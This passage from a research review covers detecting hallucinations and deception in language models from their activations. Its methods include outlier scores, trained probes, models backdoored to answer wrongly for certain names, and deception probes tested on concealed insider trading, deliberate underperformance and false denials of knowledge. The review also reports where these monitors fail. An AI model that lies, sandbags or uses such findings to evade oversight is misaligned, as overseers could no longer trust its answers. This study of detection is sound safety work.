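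Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default, and that a wrong answer is an ordinary attempt for which the fact is missing. Claude 3.5 Haiku does the reverse and declines to answer by default. Qwen's default doesn't support the outlier view either, because its hallucinations would resemble its other attempts. Llama 3.2 3B is closer to Claude, and refused 97.5% of the questions about the later period that it didn't answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference between models to their post-training.

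### Facts that appear only once

The questions themselves don't have to be unusual either. Kalai and colleagues' theorem about arbitrary facts, which earlier supported the link between thin training data and hallucination, assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as the training data. It uses the singleton rate:

singleton rate = number of questions answered exactly once in the training data / number of training examples

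An example in which the response is "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer.

Suppose the training data contain ten statements about birthdays: five about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two obscure people. The singleton rate is 2/10 = 20%. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source will be about people who are not among the ten statements. (Ten is too few for a reliable estimate, but the method works well with large samples.)

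The model may perfectly remember both birthdays that appear only once in its training data, but we can use them to estimate how many people the data missed. A guess about someone it missed has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If 20% of birthday questions are about such people, a model that always answers would get 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%, of all birthday questions wrong, even if it remembered its training data perfectly.

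These questions are new to the model but not out of distribution. They have the usual format, ask for the usual kind of fact, and concern people from the same population. The training sample happened not to include them. An outlier score that compares such a question with the training distribution should not flag it unless rare names count as atypical, in which case it would also flag questions about obscure people whose birthdays the model remembers.

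Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper limit. In their idealised setting, some calibrated model achieves, with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≤ singleton rate − singleton rate / (number of possible wrong answers + 1) + 13 / √N

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a billion training examples, this limit is almost exactly 0.20. The lower bound for the same numbers was 0.19, so the singleton rate nearly determines the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

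*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, an empirical study from 2025, found that how much one-off facts and miscalibration contribute to hallucination varies considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so one can't predict a model's hallucination rate from its training data alone. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the basic form of the original 2023 theorem becomes vacuous when the training corpus is too large relative to the number of plausible statements outside it. Kalai and Vempala avoid this with an extra assumption about how probabilities are distributed.

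Whether a missing fact leads to a hallucination or a refusal depends partly on incentives. Most tests of language models give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. With t = 0.75, an error loses 3 points. A model that is 60% confident would then have an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answered and 0 if it said "I don't know". Under ordinary marking, its expected score for answering would be 0.6 points.

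### Familiar names and reliable answers

An unfamiliar fact and an unfamiliar activation can therefore come apart, and one experiment measured both on the same names. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Each prompt asked who the person is. Brzezinka recorded how concentrated the activity inside a feed-forward block was at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything:

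neuron's share = its squared activation / sum of all squared activations

concentration = sum of the squared shares

If four neurons are equally active, each has a share of 0.25 and the concentration is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If their activations are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the shares are 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the concentration is 0.82. Brzezinka expected activity to be more concentrated when a model recalls a known name than when it tries to answer about an unknown one. A second measure used the entropy of the same shares.

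The table shows the AUROC of the better measure for each comparison, and the number of famous athletes for whom all five sampled answers were right. Another language model graded the answers. It allowed omissions but counted an invented major achievement as an error.

| Model | Famous or invented | Famous or obscure | Right or wrong about famous | Famous athletes always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
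| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 33 of 42 |

Even the smallest model's activations separated famous names from the others almost perfectly, but that model often invented titles for the famous ones. The scores in the fourth column are inflated because Brzezinka used the labels to pick the best layer for each comparison. With 84 names, this procedure averaged about 0.65 on shuffled labels. The comparison of right and wrong answers has only 42 names, and the 0.83 depends on six correctly described athletes. A trained probe reached 0.93 on the 11B model, but only nine athletes had wrong answers there.

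The concentration measures need no training, but they aren't strict outlier scores, because they don't compare an activation with a reference set. They show that an unfamiliar name can produce a strong, general signal in the model's activations. Separate probes trained to tell famous names from invented ones also transferred well between athletes, writers and musicians, with AUROCs of at least 0.985. But this signal is little help in predicting whether the model will get a familiar person's achievements right.

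These Polish models almost never used the signal to decline to answer, refusing only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma-4-12B often refused when given the same prompts. It refused in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the obscure ones. It also refused for 7 of the famous ones.

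A familiarity detector should therefore help most with models that answer even when a name is unfamiliar. Training a model to decline in those cases removes many of the hallucinations the detector could catch. The remaining hallucinations are more likely to involve familiar names, including errors about facts the model knows. The largest models in these 2026 follow-ups have 12 billion parameters (Brzezinka) and 4 billion (Kazei), so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to much larger models.

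### Predicting an error before the answer

If a missing fact affects the activations for the question, a probe might predict a hallucination before the model writes anything. In *FACTCHECKMATE*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks to make this prediction for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it did not exactly match the reference. The table gives the accuracy for Llama 3 70B Instruct. Random guessing would score 50%.

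| Dataset | Question and answer | Question only | Question without its last three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-open (general knowledge) | 81.0% | 77.1% | 65.9% |
| MMLU | 87.6% | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 74.7% | 67.6% | 61.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.7% | 78.8% | 69.4% |

Adding the answer improves the probe's predictions by only 4 to 8 percentage points over the question alone. Some predictions don't require the whole question. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K, accuracy was 78.4% both with and without the question's last three tokens. The probe may therefore be detecting the general type of problem rather than a failed attempt to recall or compute something.

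Grading by exact match also makes some errors easy to predict. Alnuhait and colleagues turned MMLU's multiple-choice questions into open questions, and a model is unlikely to reproduce a long reference answer word for word. A probe could predict errors well on these questions by recognising which ones call for long answers.

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, improve on the same idea by inserting a few embeddings into the prompt and training them together with a linear probe, while the language model's weights stay fixed. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters on TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, their method, which reads activations before the answer, beat an ordinary linear probe that reads them after the answer.

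However, the inserted embeddings change the activations, so the result shows what a model can be trained to compute about a question, which may differ from what its activations contain in normal use. The method also transferred poorly to new datasets. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained it on two of three datasets and tested it on the remaining one each time, using Gemma 3 12B, the AUROCs were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.52.

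### The role of question difficulty

Before a model writes its first token, its activations are the same for every answer it might sample, so they can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. At most, they can indicate how difficult the question is for that model, meaning how likely the model is to get it wrong. Researchers need to test whether the activations contain more information about this difficulty than the text of the question does.

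A probe could score well here by recognising hard questions, just as a detector could score well on RAGTruth by recognising error-prone tasks. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) finds that most studies predicting the outcome of reasoning from activations don't control for difficulty, although activations are known to encode it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to write conclusions from premises. Four simple features, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted errors on new data better than any probe of the activations before the answer.

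Kazei compared probes with classifiers that use only the question's text, its subject and a rough difficulty category. For Qwen3-1.7B, the activations added at most 3 percentage points of accuracy on Kazei's own questions. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity, they added 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.8 for Qwen3-4B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Model size can't explain the larger gain for Llama, because Qwen3-4B is the larger model. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly, which the reports on the other models don't describe.

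The evidence from larger models is more favourable to the probes. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a simple probe on TriviaQA questions for six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and compared it with classifiers that read the question through a separate text-embedding model. The best text classifier did slightly better on new TriviaQA questions. But the probe's AUROC was higher than the best alternative's by 10 to 22 percentage points on questions about the birth years of notable people, and by 5 to 18 points on questions about which country a city is in. The signal was strongest in Llama 3.3 70B. No method worked well on GSM8K.

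A text classifier can learn that birth years are hard to recall, but it has no direct information about how familiar the name Thabo Mbeki is to a particular model. That familiarity could explain why the probe does better than the classifier, and why it fails on school arithmetic, where names hardly matter. But the probe learned from answers labelled right or wrong, so its success doesn't show that the activations before an error are atypical.

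More information becomes available once the model starts to write. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined activations early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer. In comparisons across questions, the activations added little to a baseline that included question difficulty. They could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, because the two lines of reasoning had already diverged.

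## Confident falsehoods and common misconceptions

Models give some wrong answers with high certainty and about familiar subjects, so checking for uncertainty or unusual names won't catch them. These errors arise in at least two ways, neither of which requires an intent to deceive. A model may be able to answer a question correctly but give a wrong answer when the prompt changes slightly, which is called an error despite knowledge. It may also repeat a misconception that is common in its training text, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains.

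Rewording the question helps to tell the two apart. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that an equivalent phrasing corrects, which it calls semantic illusions, from errors that recur under any phrasing, which it calls confabulations. If one phrasing elicits the right answer, the model had the knowledge all along. A misconception should usually recur. (Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" almost the other way round, for wrong answers that change arbitrarily.)

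### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors that meet three conditions:

1. The model consistently answers the question correctly.
2. It gives a wrong answer after a seemingly trivial change to the prompt.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold.

Simhi and colleagues call these errors CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence".

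To test whether the model knew the answer to each question, they collected six answers, one by greedy decoding and five by random sampling, and compared them with the reference answer by exact match. They then asked the same question after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students, Alice and Bob, take a test they only need to pass, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.

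They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two highest probabilities, and by semantic entropy, which is low when sampled answers agree in meaning. For each measure, they chose the certainty threshold that minimised the total number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. Between 10% and 40% of the errors despite knowledge were above the threshold.

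That range alone is weak evidence, because some wrong answers will exceed any useful threshold if the certainty of right and wrong answers overlaps at all. Stronger evidence is that confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For the chat version of Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions that led to a confident error with at least one introduction did so with both, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size.

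A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more kinds of introduction, including plain instructions to be accurate. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters gave wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions they could answer correctly. When told to be truthful, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Between 9% and 43% of the models' errors were confident. The introductions may not be the only cause of the errors, because the knowledge test included three example questions with answers and the altered prompts included one.

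Confident errors despite knowledge are a small share of all errors on trivia questions. Mistral 7B consistently answered 64.6% of TriviaQA questions correctly, but it failed on 4.9% of those, or 3.2% of all questions, when the prompt included an ordinary introduction. It never answered another 31.8% correctly. Errors despite knowledge therefore make up about one in eleven errors. About 18% of them were confident by first-token probability, which is roughly one in sixty of all errors.

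The share can be much higher when a question sets two associations against each other. Hu and colleagues' test asked models to choose between two similar scientists. One version of Claude answered both separate questions about the relevant facts correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These wrong choices made up 61% of its errors. Hu and colleagues did not report how certain the model was.

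Six correct answers are good evidence that a model has the relevant knowledge, but it may also have that knowledge when all six answers are wrong. *HACK* checked the classification by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. The vector was the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors made despite knowledge, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. The difference supports the classification, although the second figure suggests that the model had the knowledge to answer a few of those questions.

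Scores based on closeness to a decision boundary are poorly suited to detecting confident errors, but probes trained on labelled examples do better. In *HACK*, a probe trained on errors from one kind of introduction worked almost as well on the others. Probes also lost little accuracy on confident errors, whereas methods based on certainty lost a lot. Errors a model makes despite knowing the answer therefore leave some trace in its activations. Neither study measured whether these errors are outliers, and a probe could detect them from a small shift in one direction.

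### Certainty after chat training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted all confident errors, whether or not the model could have answered correctly. They compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their chat versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They classed an answer as wrong if it contained no accepted form of the right name, and as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

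The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each, and the chat versions made 560 to 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. The chat versions gave a larger number of confident answers, but this explains only part of the increase, because 11% to 26% of those answers were wrong, compared with 3% to 4% for the base models. Sampling more answers would often not help, because in 68% of the chat models' confident errors, repeated samples produced the same wrong name.

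Huang and colleagues studied how such errors form using the logit lens, which applies the output layer to activations from earlier layers. In Mistral 7B, the gap between the top two logits stayed near zero for about the first 85% of the layers and then rose above 4. The pattern was the same for confident answers whether they were right or wrong, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the internal representations give no early warning of an error.

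The evidence does not support a claim this strong. The logit lens shows only what the output layer would decode from an activation, so it would miss a signal in other directions. Huang and colleagues also selected both groups for a final probability of at least 0.95, which guaranteed that the paths would end similarly.

Huang and colleagues also tracked the rank of the right answer's token. It ranked below 50th in more than 35% of confident errors, which they describe as suppression. In the other cases, up to 65% of the errors, it was among the top 50 of more than 30,000 tokens. The model may have retained some information about the right answer, or the right name may have ranked high only because it is the same kind of name as the wrong one. Huang and colleagues favour the second explanation because linear probes of the middle layers did not find the right name.

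### How TruthfulQA was built

Lin and colleagues built the TruthfulQA test set to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false statements with a high likelihood under the training distribution. For example, GPT-3 answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a misconception that people often write. It also gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, but that error came from failing to learn multiplication, not from imitation. A model that learns its training text better should make fewer errors like the multiplication one and more imitative ones.

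Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and removed those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, to which they added 380 that they didn't test on the model. Every question comes with true and false reference answers and a source.

Choosing questions that a model gets wrong could also select for odd wording, so Lin and colleagues ran three checks. In a second family of models, not used to select the questions, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better instead of worse. Paraphrasing the questions barely changed the scores, as one would expect if the errors came from misconceptions rather than wording.

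The set has several limits. "No comment" counts as a truthful answer. An outside checker disagreed with 7% of a sample of the reference answers, although the checker was probably wrong in some of those cases. The filter used a single model from 2020, so the questions may not elicit misconceptions from newer models. The questions have also been public since 2021, so recent models may have seen them in training with the right answers.

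### Why a misconception should look typical

If a false statement is common in the training text, the model's activations when it repeats the statement should resemble those produced by similar training passages. For example, the claim that smashing a mirror brings bad luck may be more common in the text than the correct answer, that nothing in particular happens.

Suppose 70% of the passages about a subject state a misconception and 30% reject it, and the activations of the two groups form clusters of the same size and shape. The misconception's cluster is then more than twice as dense. An outlier score that uses these passages as its reference set would rate the true statement as more anomalous than the misconception, so its AUROC for detecting falsehoods would be below 0.5.

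The argument is weaker than it looks, because highly probable text can still produce an atypical activation. Chat training can also change what the model writes and how it represents that text. Still, the argument implies that misconceptions should be among the hardest hallucinations to catch with an outlier score.

### Errors that share the right answer's frame

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, reaches a similar prediction without looking inside the model that wrote the answer. The method uses sentence encoders, separate networks that turn a whole text into one list of numbers and place related texts close together. Marín measures the angles between these lists and distinguishes three types of hallucination:

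- Unfaithfulness: the answer stays closer to the question than to the document it should draw on.
- Confabulation: the answer leaves the region of topically appropriate answers, for example by inventing an institution or a mechanism.
- Factual error within the frame: the answer shares the vocabulary, names and sentence structure of the right answer, as when "Sydney" replaces "Canberra" as the capital of Australia.

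Encoders learn from how texts are used, not from whether they are true. Marín therefore predicts that the angles between embeddings can be used to detect unfaithfulness and confabulation, but not wrong details within the right conceptual frame.

The score for unfaithfulness is a ratio:

grounding index = angle between answer and question / angle between answer and document

An answer 60 degrees from the question and 40 degrees from the document scores 1.5 (60/40), which suggests that it used the document. An answer 40 degrees from the question and 50 degrees from the document scores 0.8 (40/50). On HaluEval, this score had an average AUROC of 0.805 over five encoders. Plain cosine similarity between question and answer reached 0.941 with one encoder, so telling these answers apart did not require the document.

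For confabulation, Marín averages the directions from question to answer across a set of verified pairs. The directional score of a new answer is the cosine between its direction and this average. On ExpertQA, a set of claims checked by specialists, the score had an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.45 for a standard classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. On biographies written by GPT-3, the directional score did worse than that classifier by 0.13. Marín attributes this to the biographies mixing confabulations with errors within the frame, but this explanation is untested because the labels do not separate the two.

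TruthfulQA supplies the test for errors within the frame. The table gives the AUROC for telling its true answers from its false ones.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Directional score, average direction from other questions | 0.535 |
| Directional score, average direction from all true answers | 0.579 |
| Cosine similarity of question and answer | 0.365 |
| Classifier of whether one text follows from another | 0.311 |
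| Classifier trained on the encoder's output with labels | 0.731 |

The first result is statistically indistinguishable from chance, as predicted. Marín attributes the 0.731 to style, because the true answers tend to be longer and more hedged than the false ones. This is plausible, especially since Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison of wording alone also scored well above chance on TruthfulQA. But Marín did not repeat the test with answers matched for style, so the classifier may also have used something other than style.

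The AUROC of 0.365 fits the prediction less well than Marín suggests. If angles held no information about these errors, it would be close to 0.5. Reversing the score gives 0.635, so the angle does separate true from false answers. But the false answers were usually closer to the question, which is the opposite of the pattern a detector would rely on. This may be because common misconceptions are the most expected answers, or because the false answers repeat more of the question's words.

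### Falsehoods written by a person

Marín also asked how much of the success on HaluEval would carry over to more natural errors. A non-expert answered 212 questions from memory on nine subjects, including medicine, finance and programming. The false answers were within 20% of the length of the right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote plausible false answers to the same questions. The detection rate is the share of pairs in which the right answer is closer to the question than the false one, so chance is 50%.

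| False answers | Detection rate, four encoders | Similarity of right and false answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 88–97% | 0.10–0.78 |
| Written by a person | 69–78% | 0.72–0.92 |
| Written by Claude | 73–76% | 0.86–0.96 |

Marín concludes that detectors with high scores on HaluEval mostly pick up traces of the instruction to write something false. The last row counts against that explanation, because Claude also wrote its falsehoods on instruction, yet they were about as hard to detect as the human-written ones. The high scores seem to arise because HaluEval's false answers are often very different from the right ones.

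Detection also varied by subject. It reached 88% in areas such as general science, where the writer borrowed vocabulary from a neighbouring topic, for example by describing the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a way to correct protein folding. It was only 57% in technical areas, where a false answer could take the same form as a correct one.

One English-speaking person wrote all 212 human falsehoods, so the range of 69% to 78% may partly reflect that person's habits. The detection rate also depends on having the right answer for comparison, which a detector in use would not have.

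A more basic limit is that a sentence encoder processes only the finished text. It can place "Sydney" and "Canberra" in nearly the same position even if the model that wrote them had very different activations in the two cases. Marín's results therefore show that the text contains little information about such errors, but they don't establish what the model's activations contain.

### Misconceptions in a model's activations

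In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) fed TruthfulQA's true and false answers to 11 open-weight models of 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained on the models' activations for labelled answers had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97, and did far better than semantic entropy or asking the model whether an answer is true. On ordinary questions, the other two methods did about as well as the probes.

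Scores computed without labels did much worse, at 0.51 to 0.62. Cho and colleagues included the local outlier factor among these methods, so their study is one of the few direct tests of a strict outlier score on misconceptions. Local intrinsic dimension, which had worked fairly well on Yin and colleagues' ordinary questions, reached only 0.51 to 0.58 here.

Answers that models write themselves show a similar pattern. In the OpenHalDet results for Llama-3.3-70B on TruthfulQA, a labelled probe did well, while HaloScope, which is close to an outlier score, was barely above chance. NCI and fDBD, tested on a smaller Llama, scored between the two. Activations therefore contain information about these errors, but most of it is in a direction found using labels or in signs of indecision. Distance and sparsity scores detect little of it, as expected from the argument from imitation.

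Style could account for part of the probes' success. Cho and colleagues balanced the lengths of the answers and removed the effect of length from the activations, but the effects of hedging and tone may remain. Probes trained on one dataset also transferred poorly to others, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several datasets at once raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 in chat models with at least a billion parameters, which suggests that different kinds of question share some of the signal.

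### Does the model hold a record of the truth?

When a model makes an error despite knowledge, its other answers show that it has the right one, but there is no such proof when it repeats a misconception. Lin and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging GPT-3 to be truthful made more of its answers truthful, but the share that were both true and informative did not change significantly. The model may have become more evasive without having better answers.

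Even a successful probe may not be detecting truth as people understand it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the encoded notion of truth as consistency with most examples in the training data. By that standard, a myth that most texts repeat would be encoded as true. A probe that learned the direction from ordinary facts would classify the myth as true, while one trained on TruthfulQA's labels could classify it correctly by detecting features that popular myths share.

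A probe may instead track the answer that the model has settled on. *Not One Belief* (2026) followed Qwen2.5-7B through conversations and found that a fixed probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. A model that repeats a misconception has settled on it, so such a probe would not flag the error.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that even a model's internal states often lack the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones. It cites as evidence that probes transfer poorly and that models make confident errors. The second point is weak evidence, since *HACK* found that probes could detect many such errors. For misconceptions, the information may be absent, but this probably varies from one to the next. Many texts mention the myth about the brain only to reject it, so a model could have learned both the claim and the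 rebuttal. If nobody has corrected a mistake in writing, the model may have no internal information that marks it as false.

### An experiment that could tell

For real misconceptions, nobody knows exactly what a model has read. A researcher could get around this by inventing several hundred pairs of towns and controlling every document about them:

1. Train a model on many documents which state that the first town in each pair is larger. For half the pairs, add separate tables of population figures from which it follows that the second town is larger. No document states this conclusion.
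2. Train another model with the two towns in each pair swapped throughout, so that differences in names and wording cancel out.
3. Keep only the pairs for which the model names the wrong town under several phrasings, but gives the right populations when asked for them separately. For pairs without tables, require only the same stable answer about which town is larger.
4. Train a probe on true and false statements about unrelated subjects, and apply it to both versions of each claim.

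The accounts above predict different results.

| What the probe reads | Claim repeated, no tables | Claim repeated, tables contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with most of the text, or the model's own answer | Prefers the repeated claim | Prefers the repeated claim |
| A record of the truth | Prefers the repeated claim | Prefers the correct claim |
| Nothing relevant | No preference | No preference |

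The contrast between the two columns matters more than the probe's overall accuracy, because only the pairs with tables have a true answer for the model to represent. A preference for the correct claim would show that the model had combined the figures internally, even though it wrote the opposite. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the model might represent both figures without comparing them.

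Researchers could also use the same models to test the outlier view. They would take activations from the model's correct answers about other towns as the reference set, then compare the model's repeated falsehoods with new correct answers of the same form. If imitation makes misconceptions typical, an outlier score should have an AUROC near 0.5 for pairs without tables. A clearly higher AUROC for pairs with tables would mean that the conflict between the claim and the evidence makes the activations unusual.

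*Believe It or Not* (2025) shows that the first step is practical, since it implants false facts in models by training them on synthetic documents. However, the original Llama model rated most of these documents as highly synthetic. A model trained on them could therefore learn to associate the implanted claims with artificial text, and a probe might detect that association instead of falsehood. Generating all the documents in the same way, including those about the comparison towns, would make this less likely.

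## Deception

Here, a model deceives when it tries to mislead someone by asserting something it internally represents as false. It must therefore have a better answer available, which a model that repeats a misconception may not have. According to *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), most earlier work conflates deception with hallucination.

| Case | Represents its claim as false | Aims to mislead |
|---|---|---|
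| Inventing a doctorate for a stranger | Usually not | No |
| Writing a liar's lines in a story | Yes | No |
| Giving a wrong answer because the user asked for one | Yes | No |
| Hiding a forbidden trade from a manager | Yes | Yes |

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows that real examples are hard to place in this table. One prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the president. It assured the president that the documents were safe, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, so it was probably writing fiction. In another test, Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong answer to a user who claimed to be making a bioweapon, then told the user that the error was deliberate, so the user had no reason to believe the answer.

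*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026), a response in this dataset counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. This definition avoids the question of intent.

Even this definition depends on accurate labels. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used a language model to check the collection's multiple-choice answers about hazardous subjects. Its judgments differed from the answer key for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest, so some of the supposed lies may be correct answers.

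### What the outlier view predicts

A lie might produce unusual activations if the model rarely lies. For example, a model that names a false capital for France might represent both "Paris" and the false answer, a combination that honest answers seldom require. If training made such lies common, the model would often represent both answers, and the activations should look ordinary.

As with hallucinations, the prediction depends on the reference set. Using honest answers as the reference set might help detect even a practised lie, but it could also flag harmless fiction as suspicious.

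### Models trained to be wrong for some names

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. An anomaly detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. But normal prompts always contained the name "Alice", so the detector could have succeeded just by distinguishing the two names.

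Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names:

1. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly for Alice-like names and to follow a faulty rule for Bob-like names.
2. They collected activations for easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. This "trusted" set is the reference set.
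3. They scored hard questions with the other twelve names from each group, and measured how well the scores separated Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones.

The reference set contains no Bob-like prompts, so this is a strict outlier test. Johnston and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor (LOF) and other scores to activations and to estimates of how much each attention head affected the answer. The table gives the AUROC of LOF on activations, combined across layers. A dash means Llama did not learn to treat the two groups of names differently on the test questions.

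| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Populations of cities | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.85 | – |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Science questions | 0.62 | – |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.51 | – |

The arithmetic results count against the idea that practised errors always look ordinary. Training had made the faulty rules routine, yet the activations they produced were still far from the honest reference set. On city populations and sentiment, Llama's answers depended on the name group, so its activations must have differed between groups, but LOF largely failed to detect the difference.

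The science questions were an unfair test because "true" was the right answer to over 99% of the easy questions and "false" to over 99% of the hard ones. As a result, even honest test answers differed from the reference set.

Johnston and colleagues found that success depended on how far apart the two groups of activations were:

separation = squared distance between the groups' averages / total variance of the activations

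No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. In the earlier illustration of a small shift in 4,000 dimensions, the ratio would be 1.5²/4,000 ≈ 0.0006. The outlier scores therefore worked mainly where training had produced a much larger difference than the one in that illustration.

### The falsehood or the name?

A faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. For example, a rule that checks only the last digit of a sum correctly accepts 27 + 15 = 42 but wrongly accepts 27 + 15 = 52. If a detector responds to falsehood, it should work much better on questions where the faulty rule gives a wrong answer than on questions where it gives the right one. The table shows the average AUROC for both kinds of question.

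| Model and score | Faulty rule gives the right answer | Faulty rule gives a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, LOF | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Mistral, Mahalanobis | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama, LOF | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Llama, Mahalanobis | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The detectors flagged true answers for Bob-like names about as well as false ones, so they were not detecting falsehood. The names clearly helped the detectors. When Johnston and colleagues moved from two fixed names to the larger set, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral did worse or no better on every task except modular addition. The remaining signal could come from the faulty rule or from the model having learned to group the Bob-like names together. A third group of names, also absent from the reference set but always given correct answers, would help distinguish these explanations.

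These models also meet only part of the definition of deception. Mallen and colleagues found that probes could usually recover the right answer from a model's activations when it wrote a wrong one, so the models probably represented their answers as false. But nothing suggests they aimed to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues compare a similar model, trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice, to an opossum playing dead by instinct.

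### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

Supervised probes are the main alternative to outlier scores. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues developed a widely used one in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to Natarajan, Jain and colleagues in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), each statement in its training data, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", appears once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after one to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. Its training excludes the last five tokens, so it can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

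Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on evaluations. They also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the published code had set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive responses caught on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%. The probe also raises false alarms on fiction and harmless role-play.

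Natarajan and colleagues tested the same recipe on Gemma 2 9B. When the model was under pressure to deny facts it knew, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, meaning it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Training the probe with instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. Across ten datasets, the original instructions averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that choice used the test labels. The wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, which suggests that each probe detects a particular kind of deception.

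### When the lie is "I do not know"

On most of *Liars' Bench*, probes of this kind did little better than chance at the 1% threshold. They failed most clearly when a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it had answered correctly elsewhere. On these denials, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B.

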